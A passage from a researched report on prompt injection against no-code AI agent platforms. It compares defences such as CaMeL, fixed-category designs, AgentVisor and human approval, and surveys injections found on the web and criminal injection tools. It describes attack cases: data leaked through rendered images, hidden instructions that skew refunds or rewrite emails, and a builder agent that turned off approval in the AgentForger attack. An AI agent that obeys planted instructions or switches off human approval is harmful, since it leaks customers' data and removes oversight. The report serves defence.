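Removing C is probably the best choice for most shops, because the agent still does the research and most of the writing. But disconnecting the email tool isn't enough. In the ForcedLeak attack, data leaked when an employee's browser loaded an image in the agent's reply, so the drafts should also be plain text.

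Removing A is also harder than it looks. If the customer database contains old complaints, an agent that reads it still reads text written by strangers.

A maker might try to satisfy the rule by splitting the work between two agents, one that reads the form and one that looks up records and sends email. This fails if the first agent passes on a free-text summary, because the summary could contain the attacker's instructions. It works much better if the first agent can pass on only one of a few fixed categories, such as "late delivery" or "damaged goods".

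An agent with only two of the rule's properties can still cause harm. In the SalesBleed attacks, a stranger could make an agent post a phishing message in Slack, which required only A and C. A diagram of the rule in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) therefore goes too far in labeling every combination of two properties "Safe". As worded, the rule is meant only to avoid the "highest impact consequences".

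### Designs that keep outside text from choosing actions

The fixed categories are an example of a more general idea. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) argue that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text should be unable to trigger any consequential action. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on today's language models can offer reliable protection, so they describe six designs for agents with narrower jobs.

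| Design | How it works | What an attacker may still influence |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Which permitted action it picks, if the attacker writes the request |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool requests before it reads outside data | The details of those requests, such as the text of an email |
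| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | The answer about the attacker's own document |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and has tools, while another without tools reads outside text | The values that the second model returns |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a complete program before any outside data arrives | The values that the program processes |
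| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's message before the model writes its answer | The choice of the earlier action |

The furniture shop could combine the first and third designs for its complaint form. A model without tools reads each complaint and returns one of five categories. Software then looks up the order and sends the standard reply for that category to the address on file. Someone who hides an instruction in the form can at most make the software send the wrong standard reply. The shop can no longer send individually written answers this way, and an employee has to handle any complaint that fits none of the categories.

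Context minimisation is useful against customers who haggle with a chatbot, as in the $1 car incident. The agent turns a customer's request for a quote into a database search, then deletes the request from its context, including any instruction to offer a large discount, before it writes the answer.

### CaMeL, step by step

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2025, is the best-known "code, then execute" system. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) explains how CaMeL improves on the dual LLM design he proposed two years earlier.

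In the older design, the planning model never sees outside text, so an attacker can't add an action to its plan. But if the plan is to email a document to an address in some meeting notes, the second model has to find that address, and an instruction in the notes could make it return the attacker's address instead. The planning model would then send the document there.

CaMeL keeps the two models and adds rules about where each value may go. Suppose an employee at the furniture shop asks an agent to confirm receipt of the latest complaint. The planning model writes a short program, roughly like this:

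```
complaint = get_latest_complaint()
address = ask_second_model("Find the customer's email address", complaint)
send_email(recipient=address, body="We have received your complaint.")
```

The run then goes as follows:

1. The planning model writes the whole program from the employee's request and the descriptions of the tools. It hasn't seen the complaint and never will.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the first line and stores the complaint. It attaches tags that record where the text came from and who may read it.
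3. The second model reads the complaint and returns an email address. It has no tools, and the interpreter accepts only output in the format of an email address.
4. The interpreter tags the address as coming from the complaint.
5. Before it sends the email, the interpreter checks the shop's rules. If the address is on a list of known customers, the email goes out. If not, the system can ask the employee.

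The tags follow each value through the program. If the program computes *z* from *x* and *y*, then

sources(*z*) = sources(*x*) ∪ sources(*y*)

An email rule could then require the recipient to have permission to read every source of the message. If a message contained another customer's order, the interpreter would block it, even if the complaint contained a persuasive request for that order.

This comes close to the protection of a parameterised query, and neither model has to recognise an injection for it to work.

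### What CaMeL costs

Three papers report no successful attacks against CaMeL on the AgentDojo benchmark. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) reprints the CaMeL developers' figures for GPT-4o, Li and colleagues tested four models, and *SecureClaw* (2026) covers 629 attempts.

The loss of usefulness is large but less certain. In the reprinted figures, the agent completed 53.6% of harmless tasks, compared with 83.0% for an undefended agent in Bhagwatkar and colleagues' own tests. *SecureClaw* reports only 29 of 97 tasks completed (29.9%). Li and colleagues measured an average of 81.7 seconds per task, about 13 times as long as without a defence.

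All three papers propose rival defences, so the researchers had some reason to be less careful when setting up CaMeL. Bhagwatkar and colleagues couldn't fully reproduce CaMeL's results, and *SecureClaw* used an adapted version. The low completion rates may partly reflect those adaptations.

Some loss is built into the design, because a program written in advance can't respond to surprises. The planning model also has to know what a tool's output will look like before the tool runs. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) had to add a description of the output format to every tool before CaMeL agents could do reasonably well.

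They also found that these restrictions reduce success rates less for stronger models. On a set of multi-step professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. They ran CaMeL without rules on where values may go. A company that added such rules might see more tasks fail or have to answer more requests for approval.

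Peters-Gill and colleagues mainly wanted to test systems in which agents call other agents, as in Now Assist. Protecting each agent separately left a gap, because the second agent treats a message from the first as its user's request, even if part of the message came from a stranger. The researchers closed the gap by making agents pass outside data through a separate channel that the second agent's planning model can't read.

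| Protection | Average attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 12.9% |
| CaMeL on each agent separately | 0.2% |
| CaMeL with a separate data channel between agents | 0.0% |

The extra channel lowered task success on the professional tasks by about three more percentage points. The benchmark's attacks were fairly weak, since none succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without protection. The 0.2% is therefore better evidence that the gap exists than of how much a determined attacker could do with it.

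### How many tasks fit a plan made in advance?

CaMeL is useful only if an agent can plan its work before reading anything. *Position* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2026) examines whether agents that use websites can do this. It proposes "compile-and-execute", in which a model writes a program for the task and software runs it without letting website content change the plan.

Six annotators reviewed the 860 tasks in WebArena, a benchmark of everyday web tasks such as shopping and posting on forums. They judged that a fixed program could do 81% of the tasks without using a model while it ran. The other 19% also needed a model without tools to interpret text, for example to decide whether a review was negative. The annotators found no task that required a new plan partway through.

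These figures are an upper limit. Piet and colleagues didn't run an agent on the tasks, and they assumed that every website offered a complete set of well-described functions for software to call. The real interface of one forum in the benchmark supports only 33% of the tasks for that forum.

No-code platforms may suit advance planning better than the open web does, because their connectors already offer named actions with defined inputs. But some popular uses are a poor fit. Piet and colleagues give "read my emails and complete all the action items inside them" as an example of a task that can't be planned in advance, and a mailbox agent with open-ended instructions has much the same job.

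Fixed programs also handle small mistakes badly. If an employee mistypes "furniture" in a request and the search finds nothing, an ordinary agent tries again, but a fixed program may stop unless the model that wrote it included a step for empty results. Letting the model read the page and improvise would solve this, but it would let outside text influence the plan again. Piet and colleagues suggest asking the user before allowing this, and then giving the agent fewer privileges.

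### AgentVisor: checking each request without reading the outside text

Ying and colleagues' defence, AgentVisor, lets the agent plan as it goes, but a second model checks each tool request before the platform carries it out. This second model receives the system prompt, the user's request and a short record of earlier steps. It doesn't receive the original emails or web pages, so an instruction hidden in one can't reach it directly.

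The model asks three questions about each request:

- Does this tool suit the agent's role?
- Does the action serve what the user asked for?
- Do the details, such as the recipient, match what the user specified?

If the answer to any of them is no, the agent gets an explanation and one chance to correct the request. Agents under indirect attack completed 66.7% of their users' tasks with this second chance, but only 13.3% when the researchers made the system simply block bad requests.

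Ying and colleagues report an attack success rate of 0.65% and an average drop of 1.45% in completed tasks. Tasks took about 1.4 times as long without an attack and up to 2.3 times as long during one. This overhead is much lower than CaMeL's, but because a model makes the decision, the defense can't guarantee that an attack will fail. The platform also carries out the corrected request without checking it again.

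Most of the attacks were fixed and written by hand. The researchers also tried injections that told the checking model to skip its checks, and none worked. But they didn't use the kind of automated search that Nasr and colleagues used to break most of the 12 defences they tested.

### What a fixed plan leaves open

An attacker who can't change an agent's plan may still be able to change its result. Piet and colleagues call changing the plan "control-flow hijacking" and changing only the result "outcome manipulation". If an employee asks the shop's agent to refund customers whose goods arrived damaged, the plan has to include a refund. A model without tools reads each complaint and decides whether the goods were damaged. A hidden instruction could make it answer yes for an undamaged table, and the program would then pay the refund as planned.

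The harm is smaller than in a full hijack because the attacker gets one refund and no access to other customers' records. The shop could limit the harm further by capping refunds or requiring a photograph. But a customer could also lie about the table without using prompt injection.

The text of a message poses a similar problem. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant that emails a user's schedule to their boss. An injection in a calendar entry can rewrite the email, even though it can't change the recipient. The boss might then receive a false request, and may be more likely to act on it because it appears to come from a trusted employee.

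Rules about where a value came from also depend on the user giving the right source. In Li and colleagues' banking test, all the unauthorised requests that passed the strictest checks came from one task. They passed because the user's own request gave the attacker's account number as that of a "new landlord".

Long tasks are even harder to defend. Li and colleagues tested attacks that spread instructions over several records so that the harmful step looked like a necessary part of the work. With one model, their checker worked better than any other defence they tested, but 29.4% of attacks still succeeded, down from 76.3%.

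### Human approval

A person can decide whether an action is legitimate when software can't. An employee who sees that the agent is about to email 50 customer records to an unknown address will probably stop it, even without knowing anything about prompt injection. Salesforce relies on human approval to defend against attacks like PipeLeak, although Capsule objects that requiring it defeats the purpose of an autonomous agent.

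The objection is partly about time. If the shop's agent sends 300 emails a day and an employee spends 20 seconds reviewing each one, that takes 100 minutes. Writing the emails would have taken longer, so the agent still saves time, but much less than the shop expected.

A more serious worry is that the employee stops paying attention. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that users of its coding tool accept the vast majority of permission requests. This doesn't prove that users are careless, because if nearly all requests are legitimate, a careful reviewer would accept nearly all of them too. To measure attention, researchers would have to mix in hijacked requests and count how many the reviewers caught.

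People who approve an agent's actions can still be expected to miss some harmful ones. CaMeL's developers acknowledge "user fatigue", and Syed and colleagues list approval fatigue and excessive trust in automation as weaknesses of agents that rely on human review. Willison points out that even the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing email when jet-lagged. An employee approving the 280th email of the day is in a worse position than an expert reading one message.

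Some requests are also hard to judge. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that a technical command can look harmless to a non-programmer, and that an email can contain data in invisible characters. Reviewing is fairly easy on a desktop computer but much harder through a voice assistant.

Approval therefore works best for a small number of important actions. Suppose the shop lets its agent send routine replies to addresses on file and requires approval only when an email goes to a new address or contains more than one customer's data. If this applies to 3% of emails, the employee has nine decisions a day instead of 300, each unusual enough to deserve attention. The shop shouldn't exempt all internal messages, though. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that a hijacked assistant could ask a coworker to approve a sensitive action or ignore an alert.

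The approval screen should show the actual recipient and the full message, because a hijacked model could write a misleading summary. The agent also must not be able to turn approval off, which ChatGPT's agent builder did in the AgentForger attack.

### What makers can do today

Makers and administrators can already use many of the simpler measures. On all four main platforms, a maker can leave out tools the agent doesn't need. Each platform also has some settings of its own.

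| Platform | Available now |
|---|---|
| Copilot Studio | Restricted email triggers; accounts with fewer rights in place of the maker's; administrators' limits on connectors |
| Agentforce | Approval before emails and risky Slack actions, on by default; a list of trusted web addresses |
| Now Assist | Supervised mode for powerful tools; separate teams for agents with different duties |
| Workspace Agents | Approval for actions that change data, on by default; administrators' control over who may build agents |

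The connected system often determines whether a maker can limit an agent to particular records or fields. If a booking database has only a single permission that covers all updates, the maker needs a developer to build a narrower tool. Building such tools may be the most useful thing a company's programmers can do for a no-code agent, and it doesn't require any work on the model.

A maker can also imitate some of the safer designs, for example by building a Copilot Studio agent that runs only on topics. The agent will be less flexible, but the added safety may be worth it for a shop that mostly answers questions about deliveries.

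CaMeL and compile-and-execute require changes that only the vendor can make. The platform would have to write the plan before the agent reads any outside text, keep that text away from the planning model, and tag every value as it moves between tools. Copilot Studio's generative orchestration does almost the opposite, because the model chooses its next step after reading the results of the last one.

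Adding AgentVisor would require less rebuilding of the platform, since it only has to inspect each tool request before it runs. Copilot Studio already sends planned steps to Microsoft Defender for approval, so Microsoft could add a similar check there without changing how the agent plans. The agent would also need a way to correct a blocked request, or the check would stop a lot of legitimate work.

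## Recorded attacks, and how vendors classify reports

How much convenience a company should give up for safety depends partly on how often people attack agents like its own. Most public evidence comes from researchers, and their results depend on what they tested.

Researchers who break into an agent they built themselves, as Tenable did with its travel agent, show that the platform allows an unsafe design. If a vendor confirms a flaw in its live product, as Microsoft did with ShareLeak, then real customers were at risk. Neither kind of finding shows that criminals have used the method. Zenity's copy of the McKinsey agent was only a test version, but it led Microsoft to change the live product, so it is also evidence of a real weakness.

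As of early December 2026, the public accounts of the named flaws in Copilot Studio, Agentforce, Now Assist and Workspace Agents describe no confirmed criminal attack. STAR Labs' *Copilot Studio* (2026) reports that Microsoft lists ShareLeak as "Not Exploited". However, the OECD's AI-written entry classes Capsule's demonstrations as an "incident", the OECD's term for harm that has already happened. An attack count based on such a database would therefore include researchers' tests as actual thefts.

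A lack of known cases doesn't prove there were none. Office 365 for IT Pros compares finding the one log entry that shows an agent sending customer records abroad to finding a needle in a haystack. In several of the demonstrations, employees saw nothing unusual. But thieves usually sell stolen data or demand money for it, which tends to expose large thefts. A few small unnoticed cases therefore seem more likely than many large ones.

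### Injections on the open web

Researchers can search the web for injections, but not companies' inboxes. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) report the most thorough count so far. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of the October 2025 edition of the public web archive Common Crawl, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. They added results from two other search services and checked the matches, partly by hand. About half the matches were false alarms, such as tutorials on prompt injection. That left 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages.

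In Common Crawl alone, they found injections on 9,676 pages, or about one in 124,000. Most were not attempts at theft.

| Apparent purpose | Injections |
|---|---|
| Make an AI system produce nonsense | 8,469 |
| Protect personal information or copyright | 4,093 |
| Detect AI bots | 3,096 |
| Override instructions, with no clear purpose | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 |
| Run a command, such as deleting a database | 157 |
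| Reveal a system prompt or other secret | 13 |

Some injections had more than one purpose, and the table leaves out a few small groups. The share that counts as harmful depends on the definition. Attempts to run commands or obtain secrets make up at most 170 of the 15,387, or 1.1%. Including attempts to disrupt AI systems raises the share above half, although many of those may come from website owners who want bots to go away.

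Khodayari and colleagues then gave 100 of the injections to 13 models, in four page formats, and asked for a summary of each page. The models followed the injection in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was highest, at 8%, for small models given the page as plain text, without the formatting that would have shown the injection was hidden. In six cases, a model flagged the injection and followed it anyway. The models had no tools, so the test measured whether an injection could change a summary but not whether it could make an agent send an email.

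Google searched several editions of Common Crawl and reached a similar conclusion in April 2026. It found pranks, advice to AI systems on how to summarise a page, and attempts to promote businesses. The few attempts at data theft were crude, and some looked like website owners' experiments. Attackers didn't seem to be using the more advanced methods researchers published in 2025. However, the number of malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no absolute numbers, so the increase could be from 50 to 66 or from 5,000 to 6,600.

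In Unit 42's data, 14.2% of injections aimed to destroy data, whereas commands of any kind make up only 1% of Khodayari and colleagues' collection. Unit 42 drew on its own security monitoring, which may encounter more malicious sites than a general archive does, and it doesn't publish the number of injections behind its percentages. The 12 cases it describes are still useful as examples. One page instructed agents to send $5,000 to the page owner's account, and another instructed them to buy running shoes.

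*Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, an article by Help Net Security, describes the web as "slowly but surely filling up" with traps for AI agents. The counts support "slowly", but they are weak evidence about no-code agents because they come from a web archive, which doesn't contain the supplier emails, sales leads or help-desk tickets that these agents handle. An attacker who wanted a company's customer records would have more reason to fill in its complaint form than to plant text on an unrelated website.

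### Criminal attempts and criminal tools

Some injections on the web are plainly part of scams. In December 2025, Unit 42 found an advertisement for military glasses that used a fake discount and invented customer comments. The page contained 24 hidden attempts to make an AI system approve the advertisement. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of this working on a deployed ad checker.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports two live campaigns that the security company Zscaler discovered. One tried to make AI agents pay $3 in cryptocurrency for a bogus licence key. A small payment suits this kind of fraud because a company may let an agent spend $3 without approval. Both campaigns targeted agents that read web pages, and neither is a confirmed break-in on a no-code platform.

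Criminals have also started selling tools for indirect injection. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground*, published in July 2026, describes advertisements on closed forums for programs that put injections into emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages. Subscriptions start at about $150 a month. The calendar tool exploits the fact that an invitation can appear in someone's calendar before they accept it, so an assistant that summarises their meetings may read it.

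The tools are experimental. Proofpoint doubts that agents would read the hidden text in one of the PDF files as the seller intended, and it doesn't report how many people have bought the tools or whether they have worked. The email tool is the most relevant to no-code agents, because many of these agents start when a message arrives. A buyer who paid this price wouldn't need to know how to write an injection.

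Proofpoint suspects that criminals still target people rather than agents because deceiving people works so well. They can send a fake login page to almost any company, while an injection needs an agent with suitable tools. This explanation fits the low number of injections found on the web, but it also means criminals could change their methods as more companies use agents. Google makes a similar argument about costs and expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated.

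### What the vendor's label changes

Vendors have classified similar reports differently. Some findings received a CVE number, a public identifier that security teams use to track software flaws, but PipeLeak had none when it became public in April 2026.

| Finding | Vendor's classification | What the vendor changed | What customers had to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShareLeak | Vulnerability with a CVE number | Its own servers | Install nothing, but check for earlier leaks |
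| PipeLeak | Configuration issue, without a CVE number | Approval of emails, on by default | Keep approval on |
| Agent discovery in Now Assist | Intended behaviour | Documentation | Change their own settings |
| Flowise's CSV Agent | Vulnerability with a CVE number | The software, in version 3.1.3 | Install the new version |

Flowise customers can learn from the CVE number that they need to update. Microsoft fixed ShareLeak itself, so that record is useful mainly as a reminder to check old logs for emails an agent shouldn't have sent. Without a CVE number or an advisory, a company may learn about a flaw only if someone there happens to read the news. The ServiceNow label leaves customers with the most work, since an administrator who set up agents last year has little reason to reread the documentation.

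Vendors have a reasonable argument for using CVE numbers sparingly. If every sentence that misled a model got one, security teams would receive thousands of notices about a weakness they already knew about. A setting that works as documented also isn't a defect in the usual sense. But Salesforce changed the default after PipeLeak, which suggests that the old setting was unsafe for at least some customers, however the company classified it.

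### What a severity score measures

ShareLeak scored 7.5 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard scale for the severity of software flaws. The score comes from a formula, and the official record lists the inputs:

ease of attack = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.9

impact = 6.42 × 0.56 ≈ 3.6

The two results add up to 7.5. The four factors after 8.22 mean that the attack works over a network, isn't complex, and needs no login or user action. Each has the highest value the formula allows. The 0.56 represents a serious loss of confidential data. If the attacker could also have made serious changes to data, the score would have been 9.1.

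On a no-code platform, the second possibility depends on what each maker has built, so a single score for the whole platform can't reflect the differences between agents. An agent that can only read a list of opening hours has little to leak, while one that can edit customer accounts could do more harm than the score indicates.

Scores and labels vary even for similar attacks. ForcedLeak and ShareLeak both used a form to steal customer data. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* gives ForcedLeak a 9.4, while ShareLeak's CVSS label is "High". STAR Labs, however, lists Microsoft's own rating of ShareLeak as "Critical". The scores are therefore a poor way to decide which platform is safer.

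Microsoft's record also classifies ShareLeak as command injection, a flaw in which software fails to neutralise "special elements" in its input. The classification partly fits, because the attacker's comment imitated a system message, but an injection written in ordinary language has no special elements to neutralise.

### Is the maker or the vendor responsible?

Salesforce says that customers "play a vital role in protecting their data", and Microsoft's terms make the customer solely responsible for an agent's design. Makers do choose an agent's tools and the data it can read. If the furniture shop gives a public chatbot permission to change prices, the shop is partly to blame when someone uses the chatbot to get a sofa for free.

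Makers can only be expected to prevent what they can see and change. No maker could have fixed how Copilot Studio handled form comments in ShareLeak. With PipeLeak, customers could have required approval for emails, but only if they knew about the setting.

Vendors seem to deserve more of the responsibility on a no-code platform than for a tool sold to security engineers. They advertise these products to people who can't program, so they should expect many customers to keep the defaults. A company that buys the platform still has to decide who may use it. Office 365 for IT Pros recommends letting a limited group build agents and having someone check each agent before publication, and considers a complete ban an overreaction.

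### The sceptical case

Companies that sell protection against these attacks, including Zenity, Noma, Capsule, AppOmni and Tenable, demonstrated most of the named ones. They gain customers when a finding frightens people, and they choose what to test and which results to publish. Their demonstrations don't show how many real agents are as permissive as the test ones. The absence of confirmed criminal cases is another good reason to doubt the more alarming headlines.

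The vendors' responses are the best evidence that the findings should be taken seriously. Microsoft, Salesforce and OpenAI have strong reasons to deny that strangers could steal data through their products, yet all three changed those products after researchers' reports. Some of the permissive settings, such as agent discovery in Now Assist, were also the vendors' defaults.

A fix confirms that an attack was possible, but not that it was likely. Proofpoint, which sells security products, acknowledges that most reporting on prompt injection comes from research and speculation, not observed attacks. The findings justify inexpensive precautions, such as removing tools an agent doesn't need, but they are a weaker reason to buy a costly product on the assumption that criminals are already attacking.

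### Can the problem be solved completely?

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that there may never be a complete remedy for prompt injection. Later that month, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like scams and social engineering, is unlikely ever to be fully solved. On April 2, 2026, Gavish (2026) wrote for Google, in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, that the problem isn't one "you 'solve' and move on".

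These statements are expert judgements, not proofs. Vendors have some interest in lowering expectations, because customers who believe that nobody can prevent injection may be less likely to blame a vendor when it happens. But the statements also make the products harder to sell, so they are not just a way to avoid blame.

According to Gavish, Google's staff now reproduce each newly reported attack and generate variations of it with AI, which they use to retrain and test their defences. In the meantime, they can block an urgent threat by changing a setting, which is faster than retraining a model. Google pays outside researchers for reports, so it gets a steady supply of new attacks.

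Google had said earlier that no "single silver bullet defense" would solve the problem entirely. Willison, who quotes this, goes further and calls a filter that catches 99% of attacks "effectively worthless". That is too harsh as a general rule, but a fair warning for a company whose data a skilled attacker would spend weeks trying to steal.

If the experts are right, a CVE record can mislead customers into thinking a problem is over. ShareLeak's record lists an "Official Fix". For most software flaws, that means customers can stop worrying, but here it may mean only that Microsoft has dealt with the attack Capsule reported.
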